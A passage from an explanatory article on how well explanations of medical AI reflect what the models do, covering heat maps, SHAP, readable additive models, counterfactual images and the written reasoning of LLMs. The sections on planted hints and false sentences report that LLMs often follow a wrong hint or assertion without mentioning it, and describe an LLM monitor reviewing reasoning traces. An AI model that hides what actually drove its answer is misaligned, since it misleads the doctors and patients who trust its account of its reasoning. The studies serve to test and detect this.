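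where *x* is the image, *x̄* the baseline and *F* the model's output. The integral averages the gradient along the way from the baseline to the image, and the factor in front multiplies it by how far the pixel has moved.

Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. A late layer of an image network holds hundreds of small grids, each recording where in the picture a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight each grid by how strongly it supports the diagnosis, adds the weighted grids together, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result over the image. The grid may have only 7 by 7 cells, so that each cell covers about 2% of the picture. Much of the shape of the smooth blob that appears on an X-ray comes from this stretching.

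### Heat maps from untrained networks

People long judged heat maps by whether they looked right. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tried a stricter test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights in trained image networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, until no learned weights remained. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change completely when that learning is removed.

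When the researchers destroyed parts of the network, maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM stayed the same however much was destroyed. With integrated gradients, the sign of each pixel's score became random almost at once, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph remained visible, so a person looking at the map would probably not have noticed the change.

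In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until the networks had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit, as an analyst would expect from a good network. The researchers also compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training, and found them strikingly similar. Edges in an X-ray follow the ribs, heart and diaphragm, so a map of edges will look anatomically sensible whatever the network does.

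*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the test's outcome depends on the images used. It used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, so it was known which object a map should highlight. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. This partly restores the case for guided backpropagation, but it also makes passing the test weaker evidence for any method, because the test no longer separates good methods from poor ones. Grad-CAM's pass shows only that its maps depend on the network in some way.

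### Where radiologists would point

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) compared heat maps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines of ten findings, including an enlarged heart and collapsed lung tissue. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings as a human benchmark. The researchers measured overlap with the reference (the area shared by both outlines divided by the total area they cover) and the *hit rate*, which is how often the hottest point fell inside the reference outline. They used only cases in which the network had detected the finding correctly.

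All seven methods did worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM, the best of them, had an average overlap 24% lower than the radiologists' in the version published in 2022 (26.6% in the preprint), and its hit rate was 29.4% lower in the preprint. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or occurred in several places. For lung lesions, the overlap was 76% lower. But Grad-CAM beat the radiologists on two findings, and its overlap for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, was 56% higher. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* summarises the study for a general audience.

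The result for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, shows how hard the maps are to interpret. The network detected the devices very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, yet the hottest point lay on the device only 35.7% of the time. The network may have relied on something near the device, or it may have used the device while Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong spot. Saporta and colleagues say their test can't distinguish between these explanations. The test measured whether the maps look right to a radiologist, so even a faithful map of a badly trained network would fail it.

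Heat maps from later networks still locate findings less accurately overall than radiologists do. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) repeated the pointing test on 520 findings from the same collection of X-rays. Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of findings with a conventional image network and 38.1% with a vision transformer, a newer design. The rate for radiologists was 88.8%. On X-rays from two hospitals in Vietnam, the conventional network's rate was 32.7%. The rate also depended heavily on the finding. For an enlarged heart, which is big and always in the same place, it reached 96.4% on American X-rays from the network's own training source.

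### Removing what the explanation ranks highest

Researchers can test an explanation's faithfulness without a radiologist by deleting the inputs it ranks highest and checking whether the model's output drops. They can also keep only those inputs and check how much of the output remains.

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) tested both removing the top-ranked inputs and keeping only those inputs, in networks that predict death from intensive care records. In one comparison, removing the top tenth of inputs, as ranked by integrated gradients, lowered the prediction by 0.057. Keeping only that tenth lowered it by 0.164. The top-ranked inputs mattered more than their number would suggest, but most of the prediction depended on the rest. A SHAP variant did about as well. Attention weights (a transformer's internal record of which inputs it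 draws on) did a little worse when the top tenth was removed (a drop of 0.045) but better when only the top tenth was kept (a drop of 0.091). The paper's own method did best, with almost no loss when only the top tenth remained, though its developers designed the comparison.

The most faithful method seems to depend on the model. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026), a comparison on hospital data, recommends integrated gradients for networks without attention layers. For networks with attention layers, it found that combining gradients with attention was most faithful and about 15 times faster.

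Removal tests can also give the network unrealistic inputs, like the patient with a low haemoglobin and a normal haematocrit. An X-ray with a grey square over the heart is unlike the images in the network's training data, so the output may drop because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the heart mattered to the diagnosis. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, discusses this problem and says that vision transformers need a different kind of masking, which medical imaging researchers do not yet commonly use.

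The newest systems, vision-language models, which take in an image and produce written answers about it, do worse on such tests than older ones. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) put heat maps from medical vision-language models through three tests. The first two compared the maps with radiologists' boxes and outlines, using misplaced boxes as a control. The third covered up the image patch by patch, with 256 runs per case, to see which patches changed the answer. Every vision-language model tested failed at least one test. Ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed all three, so the problem lies at least partly in the models or in how the heat-map methods suit them. Good results for heat maps on classifiers therefore don't justify trusting a heat map shown beside a written report.

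### Two methods, two explanations

The lactate example produced 10, 25, 30 or 40 points from one model, and with real models the order of the inputs can differ too. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists from technology and finance companies, 21 of whom had often run into conflicting explanations for the same prediction. They then compared six methods on data about defendants, loans, news articles and photographs (none of it medical). On the news articles, two methods usually gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. The methods disagreed more on the loan data, which had 20 inputs, than on the defendants' data, which had 7. This suggests they may disagree even more on models with thousands of inputs.

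When LIME and SHAP scored whole regions of a photograph, 95% of their top regions were the same. But when two gradient methods scored single pixels, the correlation between their scores was 0.001. Methods may agree more on regions because an image has fewer regions than pixels. Krishna and colleagues asked users how they would settle a conflict between methods. In 86% of the answers, users either gave an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know.

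Explanation methods also disagree on medical text. In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026), SHAP and LIME were among the pairs of methods that agreed best, yet their lists of important words had an average overlap of only 0.31 (shared words divided by all words on either list). For two lists of ten words, this would mean fewer than five in common. When the model was less confident, the explanations were less stable and gave more weight to minor grammatical words. Similarly, Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM located findings on X-rays better when the network was more confident. So explanations tend to be worst in doubtful cases, when a doctor would most want one.

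*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

Clinicians may care less about the conflict than data scientists do. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), researchers showed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units a correct warning about a deteriorating patient, with two different lists of three reasons. The top reason on one list was the vital sign that later set off the alarm, which the other list left out. Most participants weren't troubled, because they would examine the patient either way. That is sensible when the alert is correct, but the scenarios included no false alerts, so the study doesn't show how the same people would treat a persuasive list attached to a wrong warning.

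### A list that only some doctors can use

A list of feature scores can be faithful to the model and still be useless to its reader. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers interviewed 13 clinicians in Austria, Germany and Italy about a planned system for early detection of cachexia, a dangerous wasting of muscle and fat, in patients with lung cancer. The system would use PET/CT scans, which show the body's structure and its sugar use. The clinicians saw a mock-up for an imaginary patient, which showed the five features that had contributed most according to SHAP beside a longer list. The features were measurements of body parts such as the pancreas, the fat of the torso and the iliopsoas, a muscle that runs from the spine to the thigh.

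Seven of the 13 doctors had called an explanation essential. Seven said they were familiar with the features, but several knew little more than their names. When asked whether they could use the list to judge the system's result, ten said no, two said yes and one gave no answer. The two who said yes were specialists in nuclear medicine, who interpret such scans but do not treat the patients. None of the oncologists or palliative care doctors, who would have to explain the result to a patient, said they could use the list. This was a small study of an unfinished tool, but the same problem is likely wherever a model uses measurements that the treating doctor never works with.

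Familiar features can also mislead, because a feature can contribute to a prediction without causing the outcome. Rajkomar and colleagues' timeline for the woman with breast cancer highlighted her antibiotics, which were presumably not what endangered her. Doctors prescribe antibiotics to patients they already believe to be infected, and a model can use the prescription as a sign of that judgement.

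### Uses that survive the criticism

In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reject after-the-fact explanations as a basis for users' trust. They argue that if a simpler account matched the model completely, the model would not have been opaque. Any simpler account must therefore differ from the model somewhere, and the user doesn't know where. This is a good argument against treating a bar chart as the model's reasoning, but it is less convincing against narrower claims, because a partial account can be accurate about the part it covers. For example, removing the high lactate from the patient with both findings does lower that model's result by 40 points. Afroogh and colleagues themselves accept that the methods are useful for debugging.

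Debugging is easier because a developer can look at many patients and then test a hypothesis directly. If "blood culture ordered" keeps appearing at the top of a sepsis model's lists, the model's predictions may depend on doctors already suspecting sepsis. The developer can remove that input, retrain the model and compare the results. Errors in some of the lists matter little, because the developer can rely on that comparison instead. Saporta and colleagues also note that heat maps can reveal when a network focuses on an irrelevant part of the image, and developers have caught chest X-ray models relying on such shortcuts.

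Attributions also contain real information. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) put warning signs and alarming but irrelevant details in short descriptions of emergency patients. In cases that the models classified correctly, 48–56% of the words that the attribution methods ranked highest came from the sentences with real warning signs, compared with about 33% for a random ranking. Irrelevant details made up 12–19%, compared with about 25% by chance. The simplest method, deleting one word at a time, did best. Still, roughly half of the highest-ranked words came from outside the sentences with real warning signs.

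A heat map can give a radiologist a reason to look again at one part of an X-ray, even if the map doesn't show what the program relied on. If she sees a small nodule at the map's hottest point, she can judge it herself. If she sees nothing there, she has learned little about whether the program is wrong, because even with the better network in the 2026 pointing test, the hottest point missed the reference outline in more than four out of ten findings. Either way, she still has to read the rest of the X-ray.

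## What do simpler models, altered images and written reasons show instead?

SHAP scores and heat maps come from a second calculation about the model, and the doctor can't tell from the display whether that calculation is faithful to the model. She wouldn't need the second calculation if the model's own arithmetic were simple enough to read. Such a model is easiest to build when the inputs are things she already has names for, such as age, temperature or a history of asthma.

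### One curve for each input

An *additive model* computes a sum, as the Wells score does, but it uses curves in place of fixed points:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{\text{chosen pairs}} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

The left side is the sum *z* from the earlier examples, written in terms of the risk *p*. β₀ is the baseline, and each *f*ⱼ is a curve that turns one input into points. The last terms cover interactions between chosen pairs of inputs. A doctor can view each curve as a line graph and each interaction as a coloured grid.

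In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues built such a model from the records of 14,199 patients with pneumonia, 10.9% of whom died. The program first fitted a curve for each of the 46 inputs, then ranked all 1,035 possible pairs by how much they could add and kept ten, so the whole model comes to 56 charts. One pair is age and cancer. The risk of death rises with age in patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it is highest in the youngest.

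A doctor can do the sum by hand. The average risk of 10.9% corresponds to a *z* of −2.1. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, which raises an otherwise average patient's risk to 14.7%. A fever above 41.5 °C adds at least 1. If it adds exactly 1, an 86-year-old with that fever has a risk of 32%.

### Why asthma seemed to protect people

The pneumonia data came from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients could safely recover at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. A different program, which learned readable rules, produced the rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

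The rule was true of the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that asthmatic patients also tend to see a doctor sooner. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept their death rate low.

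The researchers could have fixed how the network handled asthma, but they could not tell whether it had learned other patterns like this. They therefore rejected it for patient care and used logistic regression, a plain weighted sum, although this was less accurate than the network.

Their worry was probably justified. The 2015 model showed the same dip for asthma, as well as for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, presumably because these patients also get earlier and more intensive care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 conference abstract, says the old network had probably learned the same about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-learning program had produced no rules about either. A readable model shows only its own patterns, and a more complicated model trained on the same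 data may have learned others.

In an additive model, an expert can delete or redraw the asthma curve. Removing asthma from the data and retraining would be less safe, because the new model could link part of the same effect to wheezing, which is also among the 46 inputs.

A larger test would not have exposed the problem, because the patients in the test data had received the same special care. A model that predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma therefore scores better. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to know who will die given the usual care, while a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what would happen without that care.

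Someone still has to recognise that a curve is wrong, and some curves are puzzling rather than clearly wrong. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, and nobody had one between 40 and 120. Apparently, whoever recorded the data entered every normal or unmeasured pulse as zero. The model's curve continues across the gap, so a doctor who used it to read off the risk for a pulse of 80 would get a number that isn't based on any patients with a recorded pulse in that range.

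### The price in accuracy, and 4,456 charts

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions and build readable ones instead. Like Afroogh and colleagues, she holds that a simpler account of a model must differ from it somewhere. She also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. For many problems, a large number of different models predict about equally well, and she thinks at least one of them is probably readable, though finding it can take more work.

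Simpler models often lose very little accuracy on structured medical data, according to *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024), a review that relies on earlier work for this point. Caruana and colleagues tested this directly on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUROCs.

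| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (trees that correct one another) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive, curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive, curves and pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The additive model with pairs scored highest on one task and nearly tied for first on the other. The table doesn't include a neural network, but the one from the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, and the additive model beat logistic regression by 0.014. So a readable model could probably have provided most of the network's advantage. None of this carries over to X-rays or raw ECGs. The brightness of a single pixel has no medical meaning, so a curve for it would be useless even if it were exact.

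The model for predicting hospital readmission is also hard to check because of its size, with 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms. Reading the chart for every term, at one minute each, would take 74 hours. Caruana and colleagues instead show the six largest terms for each of three patients. They consider the predictions fully understandable and say that often fewer than 100 terms matter for a given patient.

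Their second patient had a predicted risk of 92.6%, compared with an average of 8.9%, a rise of 4.86 in *z*. The six listed terms, all for drugs used in cancer treatment, add up to only 1.54, so more than two thirds of the rise came from terms that are not on the list. The charts are still exact, so a doctor with enough time could account for the rest, which a list of estimated SHAP scores does not allow.

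Correlated inputs also remain a problem. For the first patient, four of the top six terms count hospital stays: ever, and in the last 12, 6 and 3 months. A stay last month counts in all four, so its effect is split among four charts and no single chart shows all of it.

### Changing the picture until the answer changes

For images, researchers can keep the opaque model and find out which changes to a picture would change the model's answer. A *counterfactual image* is a picture that a second program, a generator, has altered until the classifier's output flips. If a mole's rating goes from harmless to malignant when the generator darkens it, the classifier responds to darkness, whereas a heat map would only have marked the mole. Many of the signs dermatologists use, such as the number of colours in a mole, also overlap or spread over the whole picture, so they can't be shown by marking a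 region. Su-In Lee, one of the researchers, gives this as the reason for using counterfactual images in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024).

The most thorough medical example is from 2023. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined five programs that tell melanoma from harmless lookalikes. Two were smartphone apps, and a later version of a third had approval for use in Europe. The researchers proceeded as follows:

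1. For each classifier, they trained one generator on photographs taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument for skin) and one on ordinary clinical photographs.
2. From each original picture, the generator made one version that the classifier rated benign and one that it rated malignant. Training rewarded it for keeping the pictures realistic and close to the original, and for changing only what affected the classifier's output.
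3. Two dermatologists, working separately and without knowing which picture was which, said which of the two looked more like melanoma. They then listed the differences in their own words.
4. The researchers counted how often each difference appeared over thousands of pictures.

Much of what the dermatologists found made medical sense. Darker pigment in the mole was the most frequent difference for every classifier, and it nearly always pushed the output towards melanoma. More colours usually did the same. But the classifiers also responded to the skin around the mole, including its hair, texture and pinkness. For one classifier, 42% of the picture pairs differed in pinkness.

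DeGrave and colleagues checked this finding without the generator, since it could have changed the pinkness by accident. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images by a fixed formula and ran the classifiers again. One classifier, DeepDerm, gave pinker images more benign ratings, while Scanoma, one of the apps, gave them more malignant ratings. Both results matched those from the generator's images. A different lamp or camera setting could therefore change the diagnosis. The team couldn't repeat this check for most of the other features, because no formula can add an irregular pigment pattern without changing anything else.

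The generator can also change two things at once. The malignant versions often had darker skin around the mole, especially for a classifier trained only on light skin. This could mean that the classifier rates moles on dark skin as more dangerous, or that it reacts to poor lighting. DeGrave and colleagues say they cannot tell from their images which explanation is right, and that either would be worrying.

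A more basic limit is that people have to see and name the differences. The networks that predicted race from X-rays apparently used patterns that radiologists couldn't see. If a generator altered such a pattern, the two dermatologists would see no change to record. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a subtle change can have a large effect on the output, so a feature's frequency is only a rough guide to its importance. The method also requires the complete model, which several developers refused to provide.

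Newer generators make more realistic images. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of retinal scans, altered scans using diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. Eye specialists could hardly tell the altered scans from real ones. This realism rules out the objection that the classifier is responding to an unnatural image, as it may when a grey square covers the heart. But the change a specialist notices may still not be the one that flipped the classifier's output.

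### Names for what happens inside the network

A neural network for X-rays converts each image into perhaps a thousand or more internal numbers, then computes a diagnosis from them. If these numbers stood for findings such as "fluid around the lung", a doctor could read that last step much as she reads an additive model.

Developers can force this by building a *concept bottleneck*. For a model of knee arthritis, they would first train the network to score bone spurs, narrowed joint space and other signs from a fixed list. The final step then computes the diagnosis from these scores alone. A radiologist who sees no bone spur can set that score to zero, and the program works out a new result. She can make this correction in terms she already uses, which a heat map doesn't allow. However, somebody has to label the signs on many training images, and the model misses any useful pattern outside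 the list. EchoNext would be a poor candidate, since its value lies in patterns that cardiologists have no names for. The scores can also carry information that their names don't suggest. If training lets the decimals of the bone spur score vary with the patient's age, the final step can use age although it isn't on the list.

*Sparse autoencoders* look for readable features in a network that somebody has already trained. The idea is that the internal numbers are mixtures, with each number taking part in many patterns. A second, small network rewrites the list **x** as a longer list **f** in which nearly all entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild **x** from it. A common version of the training penalty is

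$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |f_k|$$

where **x̂** is the rebuilt list. The first part penalises errors in the rebuilding. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. With luck, each feature then responds to one recognisable thing. To name it, researchers collect the images in which the feature is strongest and describe what they have in common.

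The compression works well on medical images. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the internal numbers of large image models with an R² of up to 0.941, so up to 94% of their variation survived. Just ten features kept up to 87.8% of the performance on later tasks. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applied the technique to a language model for radiology. The intensive care method that kept almost the whole prediction with a tenth of the inputs belongs to the same family of methods.

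The feature labels are less reliable than the feature values. In the study by Wesp and colleagues, an LLM wrote the labels. A label such as "pacemaker" may fit the images where the feature is strongest and still be wrong, for example if the feature responds to any metal object, or to the bedside X-ray machines that hospitals use for their sickest patients. A good test would be to give radiologists the label and new images, and ask them to predict which images activate the feature. Until clinicians have confirmed the labels with a test like this, a doctor who reads "pacemaker: 0.8" has to check that explanation as well as the diagnosis.

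### Planting a hint to test written reasons

LLMs give their reasons in plain language, but those reasons need not describe what settled the answer, so they don't make other checks unnecessary. Many LLMs now write a long *chain of thought*, or reasoning trace, before the answer. The trace does affect the answer, because each new word depends on the text so far. It also gives the model room for intermediate steps, and answers tend to improve. Users often don't see the trace. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) points out that users may get a summary by a smaller model, or just a label such as "analysing".

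Researchers can test a model's written reasons without seeing inside the model. They ask a medical question, then ask it again with an added line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", where B is wrong. If the answer switches to B, the hint very probably caused the switch, so reasons that discuss only the patient's symptoms leave out the main cause of the answer.

*Faithful or Just Plausible* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models from 2025 (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5) on 100 medical exam questions. Without a hint, the models got 86–92% right. With a wrong hint, they chose the suggested option in 74–85% of cases, and accuracy fell to 15–27%. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it about half the time but followed it just as readily.

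A model trained to follow instructions may treat such a line as an instruction, as Afolabi and colleagues partly concede. That would explain the wrong answer, but not the model's failure to mention the line. Mentions were counted with a simple text search, which may have missed subtle ones.

Afolabi and colleagues also tested the reasons the models gave. Each model listed up to five steps, each with a quotation from the question, and the researchers blanked out one quoted passage at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. The researchers take this as a sign that the steps often did not produce the answer, but the remaining clues may have been enough to support it. One question describes a baby boy with repeated infections, light skin, silver hair and large bubbles in his white blood cells, all of which point to the same rare syndrome. A good doctor would give the same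 answer without the silver hair, and would still be right to list the hair among her reasons. The researchers accept that removing single steps can miss such joint effects. They also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, but ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers to correct, and the accuracy of all three models fell slightly.

### A false sentence in the record

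Patients' charts do contain false statements, though nobody writes "the correct answer is B" in one. A mistaken diagnosis can pass from one progress note to the next until it looks like established history. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) tested something closer to this by adding one sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. The sentence was either a made-up clinical claim in favour of a wrong option or a bare assertion that this option was correct.

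| Model | Chose the wrong option after a made-up claim | After a bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three, was the most resistant but still followed nearly half of the bare assertions. An assertion attributed to an authority raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong option by 71 percentage points, while one attributed to the patient raised it by only 4. An error in a doctor's note may therefore do more damage than the same error from a patient.

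For 1,153 of the questions, Linzmayer and Elhadad checked whether the models mentioned the added sentence. The visible answers left out the bare assertion in 73–93% of cases and the made-up claim in 10–54%. Only the two open models provide reasoning traces, and these left out the added sentence in 2–19% of cases. So the traces usually showed the influence, but a doctor would read the answer instead. GPT-5.4 followed the assertion in 61% of the cases where its answer didn't mention it.

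A false sentence in the question can influence a trace that never mentions it. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 such traces from the small DeepSeek model, cut them off at various points, and pasted the beginnings under the same question without the false sentence. They then had the model finish each one 30 times. When the false sentence was a made-up claim, the typical trace led to the wrong answer at least half the time once about a third of it was in place. When it was a bare assertion, nearly three quarters of the trace was needed, perhaps partly because models tend to commit to an answer late anyway. The false sentence had evidently shaped the reasoning steps, though each step might look like ordinary medical reasoning.

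A second LLM can check for signs of such influence. Given guidance on what to look for and an open model's full trace, it caught 78% of the corrupted decisions and wrongly flagged 5% of the sound ones. From the visible answers alone, it caught at most 32%. If 20 of 1,000 answers were corrupted, the check with guidance and the full trace would flag about 16 of them, along with 49 sound ones. Reviewing those 65 answers might be worth a doctor's time, but the companies that make the leading commercial models withhold the full traces.

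### A reason can be right without being the real one

Lack and colleagues conclude that users shouldn't ask LLMs for reasons at all. This goes too far for medicine, because a reason can be useful to a doctor even if the model didn't use it to reach its answer.

Suppose an LLM writes that a patient probably has a pulmonary embolism because she had a hip operation nine days ago, her heart rate is 118 and one calf is swollen. The doctor can find the operation in the chart, take the pulse and look at the leg. If all three reasons are true, they are good grounds for ordering a scan, even if the LLM produced them after settling on the diagnosis. But the doctor can't conclude that the LLM relied on them. It may have based the diagnosis on the word "embolism?" in a referral letter, and it might have written the same diagnosis for a patient with healthy legs.

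The difference matters when she wants to use the answer as a second opinion. If the referring doctor suspected an embolism and the LLM only repeated the suspicion, its agreement adds nothing, even if the three findings are accurate. Checking the findings also does not reveal what the LLM left out, such as a scan from yesterday that showed no clot. Someone also has to do the checking, and according to Lack and colleagues, fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to a source.

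A system's written reasons needn't describe how it computed its answer, so it could also give reasons against that answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this outside medicine in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed high school graduates answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve, and half of the answers were wrong. With no explanation, participants accepted 61% of the right answers and 53% of the wrong ones. With an argument for the answer, they accepted 75% and 58%. With arguments on both sides, they accepted 68% and 47%. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop from 53% to 47% is a difference of about six answers.

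## How often do doctors notice a wrong result, and do explanations help?

The high school graduates who accepted about half of the wrong answers were judging problems that most of them couldn't solve. Doctors know medicine, so we might expect them to catch more of a machine's mistakes. To test this, researchers often give doctors cases with a known diagnosis, add some deliberately wrong AI output, and count how many doctors accept it.

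### What AI-trained physicians did with planted errors

Qazi and colleagues (2026) ran a trial, published in NEJM AI, with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to the summary in NEJM Clinician, each physician got six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) about them. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. The average diagnostic reasoning score was 84.9% with the error-free suggestions and 73.3% with the flawed ones.

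About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those participants, the drop among them was about 17 points rather than 12.

Everyone in the trial had taken the 20-hour AI course, so the trial can't show what difference the course made, only that participants still made many errors after it. It therefore doesn't support Ashoo's conclusion, in his newsletter, that AI training made no difference.

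In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a different objection. They argue that the trial shows the effect of wrong information in general. A false suggestion in a referral letter might have done the same harm, and no group in the trial got the same errors from a human. This is a fair objection to calling the result *automation bias*, which means accepting a machine's advice when one has evidence that should have led to rejecting it. Older studies of chest X-rays also support the objection. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) found in *Do as AI say* that inaccurate advice made physicians' diagnoses worse. In a later study, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, doctors' ratings of the advice depended only marginally on whether it came from an AI or a human.

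A wrong diagnosis is equally bad for the patient either way. The objection matters more for choosing a remedy, because warning doctors about AI in particular may achieve little if they are vulnerable to any plausible suggestion.

A September 2026 study in npj Digital Medicine measured how many errors doctors noticed, whereas Qazi and colleagues measured how errors affected a score. Ashoo reports that junior clinicians caught only 15.8% of the *hallucinations* (false statements that an LLM presents as fact) in medical information written by GPT-4o. He adds that 13% of the clinicians caught none, and that they did no better when more was at stake for the patient. The encounters were simulated, and experienced doctors may well do better.

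### Sixty patients who did not fit their labels

A doctor who misses an error at first could notice later that patients don't turn out as the system predicted. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 physicians in two experiments. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary disease, Lyndsay syndrome. An "AI" had labelled 30 of them as having high sensitivity to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

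The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The 105 physicians still gave the drug to 89% of the "high" patients and only 56% of the "low" ones. They then rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues count 50 (70 minus 20) as the correct rating for both groups. The average ratings were 69.5 for "high" patients and 51 for "low" ones.

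The second experiment involved 118 other physicians. In it, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so the correct rating was 0. The physicians rated the drug 67.6 and 47.2.

The physicians' own treatment choices limited the evidence they saw. In the first experiment, they left only about 3 of the 30 "high" patients untreated, too few to show how often such patients recover without the drug. Someone who looked only at treated patients would rate the drug at 70, which is close to the actual ratings for the "high" group in both experiments. But looking only at treated patients can't be the whole explanation, because treated "low" patients recovered just as often and the physicians rated the drug about 20 points lower for them.

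Vinas and colleagues concede that it may have been reasonable to trust the labels, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease and did not know how well anyone had tested the AI. The study also had no group that got the same labels from a human, so the objection by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu applies here too. On the other hand, these physicians learned every outcome immediately, while doctors on a real ward learn many outcomes late or never.

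### Rejecting advice has a cost too

Accepting correct advice and resisting wrong advice are separate abilities, and a single accuracy score combines them. A doctor who rejected every output would avoid all of the system's errors but get no benefit from its correct results.

When an AI is accurate, clinicians can reject its correct advice more often than they accept its wrong advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a 2026 study, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 cases. They switched to the AI's answer in 395 of these, and 96% of their final diagnoses were correct. In the 104 cases where they rejected its answer, only 32% were correct. Over all 1,300 assessments, the clinicians corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's answer and changed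 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46, the AI had agreed with the correct first diagnosis, so wrong advice doesn't explain most of these changes.

In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), examiners also disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. They were looking for signs of disease in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer.

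AI help sometimes makes doctors better at finding disease but worse at ruling it out. *Artificial intelligence assisted reader evaluation in acute CT* (2026) reports that readers' sensitivity for critical abnormalities on head scans rose from 82.8% to 89.7% with AI, while their specificity fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. If 100 of 1,000 patients have such an abnormality, readers using AI would find about 7 more of them and raise about 50 more false alarms. That may be a good trade-off in an emergency department, but it suggests that readers accepted some of the AI's false alarms.

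### A faithful heat map of a biased model

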